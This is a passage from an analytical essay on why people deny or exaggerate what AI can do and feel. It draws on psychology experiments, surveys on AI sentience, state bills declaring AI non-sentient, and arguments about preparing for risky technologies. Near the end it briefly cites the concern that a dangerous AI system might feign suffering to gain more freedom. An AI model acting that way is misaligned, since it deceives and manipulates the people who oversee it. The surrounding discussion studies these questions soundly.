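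In this example, though, everyone who isn't already certain moves towards the study's conclusion. Different priors can explain why frequent players moved less than others, but they don't by themselves explain why the heaviest players moved away from the conclusion. That would be reasonable only if a player thought researchers were more likely to report harm when the games are harmless than when they are harmful. Some players may think this because they regard the researchers as biased, and that opinion could be fair or defensive.

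To solve this problem, researchers have to assign the unpleasant consequences at random, not just add more participants. Random assignment means that the people who face the consequences start with the same beliefs, on average, as those who do not. Engelmann and colleagues did this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). Their participants identified patterns on a screen, knowing that some patterns might bring an electric shock. They were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it might bring a shock, and the bias was greater when the pattern was ambiguous.

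Since the experimenters decided which patterns were dangerous, the participants' past experience cannot explain the result, which is good evidence that dread can lower belief. A faint pattern on a screen is much simpler than a forecast about machine minds, but the effect of ambiguity suggests that wishful thinking might influence how people judge forecasts even more.

### Experiments on AI

Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, looked for denial of AI's risks in interviews with 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and other fields. Each person first rated eight statements about AI from 1 to 10. They then read one of three invented stories, each about a different event: an algorithm discriminating against people, an AI system exposing personal data, or an AI solution to an energy shortage causing a blackout. Participants rated the statements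 again, discussed them, read a related newspaper headline and rated the statements a third time.

Their answers became more worried:

| Statement | Before | After the story | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my well-being | 4.67 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| AI companies need stricter regulation | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

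Meier and colleagues found what they call reluctant acceptance, though they had expected people to deny the risks. Participants knew about the dangers to jobs and privacy but felt they could do nothing, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?" On Witte's model, people who see a threat and feel powerless should become defensive. These participants seem to have avoided thinking about the subject, but they still believed in the danger.

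The numbers are very weak evidence. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just read a story about an AI disaster may guess what the interviewer hopes to hear. The table also apparently leaves out a participant, because averages of 3.50 and 8.25 are possible with whole-number ratings from 12 people but not from 13. Meier and colleagues treat one participant's expectation that AI would mainly benefit his or her work as optimism bias, without showing that the expectation was wrong. They describe the study as exploratory and its results as preliminary.

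A much larger study supports the same conclusion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, who saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harm to society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and did not make them less concerned about immediate harm. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so these people had not chosen to hear a warning, unlike the audience at Soares's Harvard talk.

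If frightening news about AI usually provoked disbelief, these headlines should have reduced concern or left it unchanged. The rise in average concern doesn't rule out denial in a minority. We also can't tell from this result whether people would have believed the same evidence more readily if its implications had been pleasant, because a headline about catastrophe changes both the evidence people have and how they feel about it.

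### An experiment that could decide the matter

To test whether the threat itself lowers belief, researchers would have to keep the evidence about AI fixed, assign the consequences at random and pay participants to be accurate. They could begin by giving an AI system 100 difficult tasks, such as running a simulated laboratory for several weeks without help, and keeping the score secret. Participants would then estimate the chance that the system had completed at least 80 of them.

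Everybody would read the same two pages about the system's performance on earlier tasks, including reasons to expect success and failure. A computer would then choose one of four further pages for each person:

- The *catastrophic* page quotes experts who think that systems with this ability would escape human control.
- The *catastrophic page with a remedy* adds something the reader can do, with good evidence that it helps.
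- The *welcome* page quotes experts who think that such systems would cure major diseases.
- The *dull* page quotes experts who think that the ability would change little.

All the quotations would be genuine, and none would contain information about whether the system can do the tasks. A trial run would have to confirm that readers found the catastrophic and welcome pages equally important and credible. Otherwise, readers might give different estimates because they had thought harder about one page or trusted its experts more.

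Half of the participants would receive a flat fee of $2. The others would receive up to $100, according to this rule:

payment = $100 × (1 − (*r* − *x*)²)

Here *r* is the probability the participant reports, and *x* is 1 if the system completed at least 80 tasks and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a participant's expected payment is highest when she reports what she believes. If she thinks the chance is 70 per cent, her expected payment is $79 if she says so, but $70 if she reports a more comforting 40 per cent.

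If motivated denial is at work, readers of the catastrophic page should give lower estimates than readers of the welcome page. Ordinary doubt should produce no difference, because both groups have the same evidence, and random assignment makes their prior beliefs the same on average. Comparing each group with readers of the dull page helps show whether dread lowered one group's estimates or hope raised the other's.

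The payments would show whether the bias affects people's beliefs or only their answers. If the gap appears with the flat fee but disappears when people are paid for accuracy, they were probably giving a comfortable answer that they did not firmly believe, or had not tried very hard. If the gap remains when a wrong answer costs them money, the prospect has affected what they believe.

The page with a remedy tests Witte's idea that powerlessness turns fear into denial. If she is right, readers given something useful to do should give higher estimates than those who read only about the catastrophe. If powerlessness only stops people from acting, the remedy should change how many act but not their estimates. Researchers could also measure avoidance by offering everyone a free page about newer systems after they give their estimates, and recording who opens it.

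The experiment would need about 6,300 people, or roughly 780 in each of the eight groups. With that many, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if payment removes a gap of *d* = 0.2, which is somewhat smaller than the average effect of a frightening message. If the gap were close to zero in a sample of this size, dread could not explain much of the disbelief in what AI can do, at least among people like the participants.

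To test beliefs about danger, researchers need a different version of the experiment that, like Kunda's caffeine study, varies who is threatened and not the danger itself. They could give each participant a $100 bonus and randomly assign it to be managed for a month by an AI system or held in an ordinary savings account. They would then show everyone the same evidence and ask how likely it is that the system made a ruinous mistake in tests already completed, again paying for accuracy. People whose money depends on the system have more reason to hope that it is safe. They also have a financial reason to report a *higher* chance of a mistake, since the accuracy payment would partly compensate them if the news were bad. If they still gave lower estimates than people with savings accounts, the difference would be hard to explain without motivated denial.

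## Why people may refuse to see minds in machines

People who say that a machine has no mind may mean that it can't do what minds do, such as reason or write poetry, or that it can't feel anything. The two claims are different, since a program could diagnose illnesses better than any doctor without feeling anything. Tests can settle many questions about what a machine can do, so someone who rejects their results may be in denial even by Bardon's strict standard. But scientists have no agreed test for feeling, so it is much harder to show that someone who doubts a machine can feel is resisting good evidence.

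### What people consider essential to being human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began discussing people's reactions to AI when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they noticed that people often became defensive about such milestones and turned to what AI still couldn't do. They suspected that people who felt less unique would change their criteria for being human. Drexler had similarly complained that people keep changing the definition of intelligence.

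They tested this in five studies with 5,111 people. They listed 20 human attributes, ten they thought people share with AI, including logic, language and memory, and ten they thought were distinctively human, including humour, love and morality. A survey of 200 people broadly supported this division. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

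However, people who read about AI did not rate logic or language as less essential to being human, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. Someone who wanted to protect human superiority would have had good reason to demote logic once machines became good at it.

The ratings also don't show that anyone doubted what AI can do. The effect may not come from feeling threatened, either. A person who has just read about mopeds might say that pedals are essential to a bicycle simply because the comparison brings pedals to mind. If the effect does come from feeling threatened, a credible promise of security, like the one to the novelist, should weaken it. Santoro and Monin ran their studies shortly before ChatGPT became widely known. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they ask whether people who now use such programs routinely still feel threatened by them.

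Some researchers are changing their criteria too. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) describes a "flurry of activity" to distinguish human creativity from artificial creativity, now that AI can match people in originality and effectiveness. One proposal is to add authenticity to the standard definition of creativity, so that creative work must come from the creator's own experience, values and feelings.

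The timing of the proposal to make authenticity a requirement for creativity looks suspicious, but a new case can expose a real gap in a definition. One test is whether the proposal's supporters also apply it to people. A songwriter who writes love songs to order and feels nothing while doing so would fail the new definition. Supporters who accept that he isn't creative are applying a consistent standard, while those who make an exception for him are probably using authenticity to keep machines out.

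*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that giving human intellect a permanent special status could turn into a "god of the gaps" philosophy. The phrase originally described crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, which leaves less to credit him with after each discovery. People who base human worth on what AI can't do likewise have less to base it on each time AI gains an ability. They could avoid this by valuing human work for other reasons, as a father can love to hear his daughter play the piano without believing that she plays better than a recording.

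### The bias against AI art

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less when they believed AI had made it, and they considered it less creative and felt less awe. The bias was stronger among people who think only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues conclude that people devalue AI art to defend a worldview in which creativity is uniquely human.

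But people can devalue a machine's work without doubting its ability. A participant who dislikes a picture because AI made it has accepted that AI made it. People often care where a thing came from as well as how good it is. A grandmother may prefer her grandson's drawing to a stranger's better one without thinking that her grandson draws better.

People who think creativity is uniquely human show a stronger bias against AI pictures, but this finding, like the study of video game players, doesn't establish whether the bias is motivated. Anyone who holds that belief should consider an AI picture less creative, whether the belief comes from wounded pride or from careful thought about what creativity is.

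Later research has mostly confirmed the bias, though it is usually modest. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many earlier experiments. Believing AI was involved in an artwork had a small negative effect on what people perceived in it, their emotional response and their liking for it. The negative effect on judgements that draw on knowledge and meaning was moderate. The bias varied with age, which may mean attitudes are changing between generations. It also varied so much between studies that De Rooij doubts it is a general feature of how people respond to AI art.

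Readers show a similar bias. Across 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, participants rated writing 6.2 per cent lower on average when they believed that AI had written it, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing the researchers tried, including giving the AI more human qualities and presenting the writing as a collaboration, reliably reduced the bias. Before extending the research to these 16 experiments, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) had reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that telling people about AI's involvement made no meaningful difference to their evaluations.

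In one of these experiments, the bias disappeared once the researchers took into account how much effort readers thought had gone into the story. Readers may therefore have been rewarding effort, as people do when they prefer a hand-knitted jumper to an identical one from a factory. But the dislike could also have come first, because readers who dislike a story may assume that its author didn't try hard.

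### Do people doubt the ability itself?

*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) came closer to measuring beliefs about ability. It asked representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge three slogans for a campaign about drinking enough water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but people who believed AI had written them rated them lower and had less trust in the author's ability to write a good one. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own. The campaign's topic seems unlikely to threaten anyone's view of humanity, but AI's ability to write the slogans might.

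In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny report experiments with 6,801 people. Participants who thought AI had produced a joke, story, poem or picture became more confident in their own creative ability than those who thought a person had produced the same thing. This happened even when the work was good. They suggest that people regard AI as a weak competitor in creative work and feel better by comparison. The effect was smaller for factual tasks, in which people consider AI their equal or superior.

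These participants underrated AI relative to a person who had done identical work. But they credited AI with factual abilities, so they don't seem to have been refusing to recognise machine abilities in general. They may have resisted the claim about creativity because creativity matters more to how they see themselves, or because the AI jokes they had heard before were bad. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes another result that doesn't fit a general refusal. The more AI had supposedly contributed to a work, the less deep and authentic people found it, but the more original they thought it was. People determined to keep creativity for humans would have little reason to rate those works as more original.

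Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, tested whether seeing AI art makes people feel more threatened by AI. They showed some of their 470 American participants pictures attributed to AI, others the same pictures attributed to a human artist, and a third group no pictures. People liked the pictures less when they thought AI had made them, but they did not find AI more threatening or think that it had more of a mind. Among those who saw supposed AI art, people who liked it more tended to see less of a threat to human jobs and safety. If being impressed by a machine frightened people, they should have seen more of a threat. However, Malecki and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which AI music and art did increase people's sense that AI threatens human identity.

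Brief cues about a picture's meaning can also reduce the bias against AI art. In *Where does the bias begin?*, people who saw pictures without any explanation rated them 5.17 on average when they believed a human had made them and 4.77 when they believed AI had. Among people who received such cues, the gap was only about 0.12. The cues don't restore human uniqueness, so some of the bias probably comes from assuming that an AI picture has no meaning to look for. Other people may object to AI art on moral grounds, a possibility that a researcher discusses in Scientific American.

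### Doubting that machines can feel

Sentience is the capacity for good or bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) reviews research on whether people would believe that an AI system is sentient. In one study, Ladak and Caviola asked participants to imagine that, in the year 2200, they had an hour's video call with Emma, a warm and friendly new colleague, and then learned that she was an AI system. In the scenario, experts unanimously agreed that Emma had real feelings, but 70 per cent of participants thought she was less sentient than an ant.

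Ladak and Caviola tried to make Emma more convincing. Other participants imagined working with her for a year, or learned that she was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Some read that she had a lifelike robot body, and others that she had a biological body with a computer chip in place of the brain. None of these changes raised her average rating much above the ant's.

Caviola suggests several explanations:

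- **Cost.** If AI systems can suffer, people might have to restrict their use, pay them for their work or give them some power. Their sentience might also challenge beliefs about the soul or humanity's special place. People may therefore dismiss the idea to avoid its consequences, perhaps without realising it.
- **Failure of imagination.** People are bad at predicting their own emotional reactions. They may picture Emma as slightly robotic, even though the description rules this out.
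- **Other people's opinions.** Someone may hesitate to believe in AI sentience because nobody else seems to.
- **Biology.** Many participants said that Emma could not feel because she was not biological. Others may think that feeling requires a soul, or that nothing people build could have it.

Of these explanations, only the wish to avoid the consequences of accepting machine minds counts as motivated denial. A person who fails to imagine Emma properly has made an honest mistake, and a person who thinks feeling requires living cells holds a view that some philosophers defend. Caviola notes that only 33 per cent of philosophers endorse functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of.

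Surveys give very different impressions of how open people are to the idea of machine minds. In Ladak and Caviola's research, 44 per cent of people thought that AI could never have feelings, 25 per cent thought it might and 31 per cent were unsure. In a 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues, only 24 per cent considered AI sentience impossible. When Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 750 Americans to predict when AI would have subjective experience, the median answers were a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and 90 per cent by the end of the century.

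People seem much more open to the general possibility of sentient machines than to the particular case of Emma. The expense and disruption that sentient machines would bring do not easily explain this difference, since they would be the same whether a researcher asks about "AI systems" or about Emma. People may find it easier to accept that some unknown machine could feel than to picture one that does. But describing a colleague may also make the expense and disruption more vivid, and the studies had different participants.

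Allen and Caviola had participants play a game against a chatbot in which they could earn more money by "harming" it. When harmed, the chatbot described its pain at length and begged them to stop. Participants chose to harm it in about 1.8 of the three rounds on average. The average rating of the chatbot's capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100 during the game, even though people who had just harmed it for money had a reason to decide that it couldn't suffer. Some participants may still have lowered their ratings to feel better about what they had done, but the average wouldn't show this.

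Many of those who held back from harming the chatbot said that doing so was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character, although few thought it could suffer much. A person can therefore treat a machine kindly without believing it has feelings, and a survey of beliefs would miss this kindness.

### The parallel with animals

Caviola compares resistance to AI sentience with the way people think about meat. He cites Bastian and colleagues (2012), who found that people attribute less mind to animals they expect to eat. This is good evidence of motivated denial, because expecting to eat an animal changes what people have at stake without changing the animal itself.

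Researchers could run a similar experiment with AI. They might show all participants a recording in which an AI system asks for a rest, then randomly assign half to make it sort insurance claims for the next hour and the other half to watch it being switched off for the night. If the participants who were about to use the system thought it less capable of suffering than the others did, their convenience would have affected their belief.

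The comparison with animals has limits, because people need less of an excuse to doubt that chatbots suffer than to doubt that cows do. A cow that cries out has a nervous system like ours and shares our evolutionary history, so pain is the best explanation for its behaviour. A chatbot has learned from enormous amounts of human writing and could produce a convincing complaint without feeling anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem.

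The way people treat animals also shows that belief may not change behaviour. Many people accept that pigs can suffer and still buy cheap bacon, which is close to what Cohen called implicatory denial. People might likewise come to accept that their software suffers and keep using it.

Some researchers use the word "substratism" for bias against a being because it is made of silicon instead of living tissue. The University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026) lists a talk by Ladak and colleagues on how to measure it. Such a measure would have to separate people who think silicon can't support feelings from people who would not care if it did, because only the second attitude is clearly a moral bias.

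### Bills that declare AI non-sentient

Some American legislators want to deny machine sentience by law. In Ohio, Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469, which would declare all AI systems non-sentient. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), it would also deny them legal personhood and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. In Missouri, Representative Amato sponsored the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (Missouri House of Representatives), which would declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness.

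One of Claggett's stated reasons is to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Fox News reports that he also wants to keep humans in charge and draw a clear line between a person and a program as AI systems act more like people.

Neither aim requires a ruling on whether machines can feel. The law already treats companies as legal persons even though they feel nothing, and it does not extend that status to dogs, which do feel. Ohio could make a hospital liable for its diagnostic program's mistakes whether or not the program suffers. Declaring AI non-sentient because sentience might lead to rights resembles solution aversion, in which people deny a problem because they dislike its remedy.

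The sponsors may agree with most experts that present systems don't feel anything, and a declaration "for all purposes under state law" could be a legal convention, like treating a company as a person, so the bill doesn't show that they are in denial. But the Missouri bill makes no allowance for future systems. It would require courts to treat a machine as unable to suffer even if scientists later had good evidence that it could.

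The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as a system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning and problem solving. A legislator could therefore support the bill while expecting machines to outperform people at almost everything.

### Seeing minds where there may be none

People can also be too ready to see a mind in a machine. Soldiers have held funerals for military robots, for example. Caviola explains that we evolved to notice faces, voices and movements that seem deliberate, because our ancestors had to recognise friends and threats quickly. We may correct a first impression when we learn how a machine works, but often not by enough.

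Modern chatbots give people plenty of such cues in ordinary conversation. PsyPost describes experiments based on Turing's imitation game in which judges often mistook GPT-4.5 for a person when researchers told it to adopt a human persona. Without those instructions, it passed for human only 36 per cent of the time. Mistaking a chatbot for a person is different from believing that a machine has feelings, but someone who notices no difference between talking to a chatbot and talking to a friend has lost one of the usual reasons for treating them differently.

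Knowing that a partner is a machine can weaken the closeness people feel toward it. Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human. This looks like the bias against AI art, since people responded differently to a machine when they knew what it was. Here, though, their caution may have protected them from a false impression.

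Some companies have a motive to overcome that caution. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of "dark patterns", designs that imitate the signals of a real relationship to exploit users. Suppose a company sells an AI companion for $20 a month. If the companion tells customers who try to cancel that it will miss them, some will believe it, feel guilty and keep paying.

Other companies would gain if people believed that AIs have no feelings. A business that rents out thousands of AI workers would not want its customers to wonder whether the workers suffer, and Caviola expects some companies to adjust their definitions of sentience to avoid regulation. He notes that ChatGPT denied having feelings when people asked. A company's statement about whether its product has feelings is therefore weak evidence.

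Users can have their own reasons to believe in a machine's feelings. *Human-AI attachment* describes research in which people become attached to AI because it meets their needs for comfort, pleasure and a sense of who they are. Caviola cites findings that about half of Americans are chronically lonely and that AI companions can reduce loneliness. When the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed the app's erotic features, many users were distressed and compared their relationship with it to one with a human partner. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), two interview participants said that losing an AI partner would be like the death of a loved one.

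A man whose only regular conversation is with an AI companion would suffer a painful loss if he concluded that it had no mind. He might therefore remember the times it seemed to understand him and forget the times it contradicted itself. This is motivated reasoning of the kind Kunda described, but it leads him towards belief in a machine mind instead of away from it.

A user's attachment to an AI companion does not prove that he believes it has feelings. People cry over characters in novels, and some users may enjoy a companion's feelings as fiction. Caviola suggests looking at what people would sacrifice. A user who gives up a holiday to pay for something that supposedly relieves his companion's pain probably thinks the pain is real.

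Researchers could also test whether loneliness causes the belief. They could recruit lonely people who have never used an AI companion and offer half of them a place in a friendly walking group for two months. Everyone would then watch the same conversation with an AI companion and estimate the chance that the companion has feelings. If the walkers gave lower estimates, the need for company was probably raising the other group's estimates, since both groups saw the same evidence.

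Mistakenly believing that machines have feelings could cause harm. People might spend money on the welfare of programs that feel nothing, or oppose safety measures because they regard changing an AI system's values as brainwashing. Caviola adds that a dangerous system might pretend to suffer in order to gain more freedom. The belief may also affect how people see each other. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that machines' social and emotional abilities led people to attribute humanlike minds to them, and that this could make actual employees seem less human.

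The same person could make both mistakes. Caviola expects people to care most about AI systems that act as friends and to overlook those that work in the background, much as many people love their dogs but ignore factory farms. A woman might worry that her AI companion gets lonely but never think about the program that processes her employer's invoices, even if both run on the same model.

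## Does ignoring a dangerous technology raise the risk?

Drexler and Rosenberg object to denial mainly because they think it leaves people unprepared for a dangerous technology, and so makes a catastrophe more likely. This argument applies whatever people's reasons for ignoring the technology. A health minister with no plan for an engineered virus leaves the country equally exposed whether he is frightened of the subject, doubts the forecasts or has never heard of them. The argument is weaker for people with less influence over preparations, such as a nurse, who barely changes the country's defences by ignoring the same virus.

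### Drexler's argument in steps

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler made the argument about AI and about molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The technology pays at every stage. A slightly better computer, or a slightly better way of building molecules, brings profits, medical treatments or military advantages. Development therefore continues even if nobody is aiming for the dangerous final version.
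2. A country that bans the work within its own borders hands the lead to other countries, which may be less careful.
3. A worldwide ban stops only the work that inspectors can see, so the technology can mature in secret.
4. The technology will therefore come.
5. People who leave it out of their forecasts will be unprepared when it does.

Drexler thought the democracies should stay ahead and use their lead to build defences, rather than simply wait for this to happen.

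Rosenberg made the argument more briefly in VentureBeat, writing that denial will not stop AI and will only leave people less prepared. For example, a legislature that expects AI to collapse like a bubble has little reason to act early to restrict the manipulative AI he warned about.

The argument relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the technology is possible, because no one can build a machine that physics rules out, however profitable it would be. The second is that preparation can reduce the harm. If it couldn't, people who ignored the technology would be no worse off than those who worried about it.

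### Opposing denial without opposing bans

Drexler's claims about foreign competitors and secret laboratories are an argument against bans, while his claim about forecasts is an argument against denial. A person can accept either argument without the other.

The computer scientist Bill Joy took Drexler's technologies as seriously as Drexler did, but in a *Wired* essay (Joy 2000) he argued for relinquishment, which means giving up the pursuit of knowledge that is too dangerous. He was troubled by a passage about machines that do everything better than people, make their own decisions and leave humanity at their mercy. PauseAI similarly takes advanced AI seriously and campaigns for a halt to it. By contrast, a physicist who thinks assemblers are impossible would leave them out of her forecasts and oppose a ban because she sees nothing to ban.

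People who support banning a technology still have a reason to prepare for it, because the ban might fail. A town can vote against a chemical plant and still train its fire brigade for chemical fires, in case the plant opens across the river. Drexler's warning applies to people who oppose a technology and then stop preparing for it.

### Rees on dangers without a long record

The cosmologist Martin Rees made a more general argument in a *Science* editorial, *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013). He wrote that people in rich countries worry too much about unlikely plane crashes and possible carcinogens in food, and too little about events that have not yet happened but could devastate the world if they occurred even once. Rees had recently helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In an interview for the World Economic Forum (2014), he said that governments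 and corporations were in denial about such risks.

Rees (2013) argued in *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks* that threats from new technologies are too recent for their record to be reassuring. He was answering the common reply that humanity has survived storms, earthquakes and plagues for thousands of years. If a danger has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through 2,000 years without one is about 1 in 500 million, so a danger that has existed that long without a catastrophe almost certainly has a lower annual risk. But the chance of getting through 60 years is about 55 per cent, so 60 years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a new danger is small.

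Rees also pointed out that people can live through a great danger without knowing how great it is. President Kennedy at one stage put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the chance was one in three, peace was still the more likely outcome, so avoiding war did not prove that the risk had been low.

Rees also suggested that ignoring one danger early on could push people into another. If governments fail to cut carbon emissions and warming is rapid, they may turn to "panic measures" such as spraying dust into the stratosphere to block sunlight. Different countries would want different temperatures, and nobody could reliably predict the effects.

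Rees uses "denial" to cover more than motivated denial. In *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity?* (2021), he blamed the poor preparation for Covid-19 on politicians and a public who focus on local matters and play down the long term. He also thought they had forgotten that an unfamiliar event is not necessarily improbable. A person could have these faults of attention and judgement without being afraid of anything. Rees didn't single out machine minds, either. In 2013 he only asked whether people should worry about the science-fiction scenario of a computer network that develops a mind of its own.

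### What preparation is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a mistaken forecast can matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain technology will arrive in the next thirty years. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Preparation would cut that to 5 per cent. The total risk is:

- without preparation: 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02
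- with preparation: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

Preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, so on average it saves money if the catastrophe would cost more than 100 times as much as the preparation. For example, a $1 billion programme is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than $100 billion.

Now suppose the finance minister thinks the chance of arrival is only 2 per cent. By her calculation, preparation lowers the risk by 0.001, so she will approve the programme only if the loss would exceed $1 trillion, 1,000 times the cost. If the true chance is 20 per cent, she will wrongly reject the programme whenever the loss would be between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

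Outside that range, her mistake doesn't change the right decision. If the loss would be $50 billion, the programme is a waste on either estimate. If it would be $10 trillion, roughly what Covid-19 cost the world economy, she should approve the programme despite her doubts. Someone who refuses cheap protection against an enormous loss therefore needs a better reason than ordinary doubt about the forecast. Scientific American's *The Survival of Humanity* gives two sufficient reasons: strong scientific evidence that the risk is too remote to worry about, and absurdly high costs of prevention.

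So far, the example assumes that preparing for a technology does not affect whether it arrives. In practice, a government that prepares will hold hearings, fund research and announce that the technology could be powerful, and some of the people who hear this may decide to build it. The risk then depends on how much this attention raises the chance of arrival:

| Chance of arrival after attention | Risk with preparation | Compared with ignoring the technology (2%) |
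|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | Lower |
| 30% | 1.5% | Lower |
| 40% | 2% | The same |
| 50% | 2.5% | Higher |

Preparation halves the danger if the technology arrives, so attention does more harm than good if it raises the chance of arrival from 20 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

Attention cannot double a chance that is already above 50 per cent. So in this example, people who agree with Drexler that the technology will almost certainly come have little reason to avoid talking about it, while people who think it unlikely have more. But attention might also bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare. If hurried preparation cut the chance of catastrophe after arrival only from 10 to 8 per cent, attention would raise the overall risk if it increased the chance of arrival from 20 per cent to more than 25.

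### Technologies that people gave up

Many people have called a technology inevitable and been wrong, at least so far. Karpf gives the example of human cloning in *the myth of technological inevitability*. After researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning. In 1998 the American physicist Richard Seed, who planned to clone people, said, "If I don't do it, someone else will." That same year, Andy Grove of the chip company Intel said that stopping technological change in general was "not an option". Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

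Drexler could reply that human cloning didn't offer rewards at every stage of development. Few people wanted a cloned child, infertile couples had other treatments, and early attempts would probably have produced many failed pregnancies. By contrast, a slightly better AI system is useful to somebody straight away. His argument is that people will build technologies that bring steady rewards, so cloning doesn't test it.

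Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, is a better test because the potential rewards are so large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has tried to cool the planet this way. Most of the benefit would go to others rather than to whoever paid for the work, which weakens the incentive, but a country that received a twentieth of it would still gain at least $50 billion a year. The restraint may not last. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets began releasing small balloons of sulphur dioxide, a gas that reflects sunlight, in amounts far too small to affect the climate.

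AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Restraint can also do harm. If infecting a hundred willing volunteers would bring a vaccine months earlier, people may die because researchers did not run the trial.

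Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, is collecting cases like these. He argued on the legal site Verfassungsblog in 2022 that people had delayed or never built many promising technologies that once seemed inevitable. He has listed about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation. The list is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. To estimate how often restraint succeeds, we would also need a list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

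Since 1986, chemists, biologists and chip makers have become much better at arranging matter on a tiny scale, often profitably, but nobody has built the general-purpose assemblers Drexler described. Researchers were rewarded for better drugs, materials and processors, which did not require such machines. A technology can be profitable at every stage without leading to the version people fear, so the profits from today's AI do not by themselves show that a catastrophic machine mind will follow. However, AI companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people, so such systems would not have to emerge as a by-product of other profitable work.

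### Pauses, bans and secret work

Scientists have sometimes stopped work without anyone else getting ahead. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that an altered microbe might spread disease. Researchers observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, but to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments. The authorities relaxed the rules as years passed without the feared accidents.

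Asilomar is weak evidence against Drexler's conclusion, because the pause lasted less than a year and the technology then went ahead. It is better evidence that people can take a danger seriously and prepare for it without losing the benefits. The biologists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, public agencies paid for much of it, and nobody was yet earning billions from it.

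The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong example of the secret work Drexler feared. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty while secretly expanding a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

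People who trusted the treaty were therefore unprepared, as Drexler would have predicted, but this does not show that the treaty made the world more dangerous. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, and without a treaty more countries might have developed them openly. The treaty also did not provide for inspections, so its failure is weaker evidence about bans that include them.

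Whether a ban reduces the risk depends on how much it lowers the chance of arrival and how much secrecy adds to the danger. In the earlier example, without a ban or preparation, the technology had a 20 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of then causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 2 per cent. Suppose a ban halves the chance of arrival. If a secret laboratory is so careless that its technology has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk rises to 3 per cent and Drexler is right. If secrecy raises that chance only to 15 per cent, the total risk falls to 1.5 per cent and the ban has helped. Governments can reduce the risk further by preparing for cheats, for example by training inspectors and rewarding people who report secret work.

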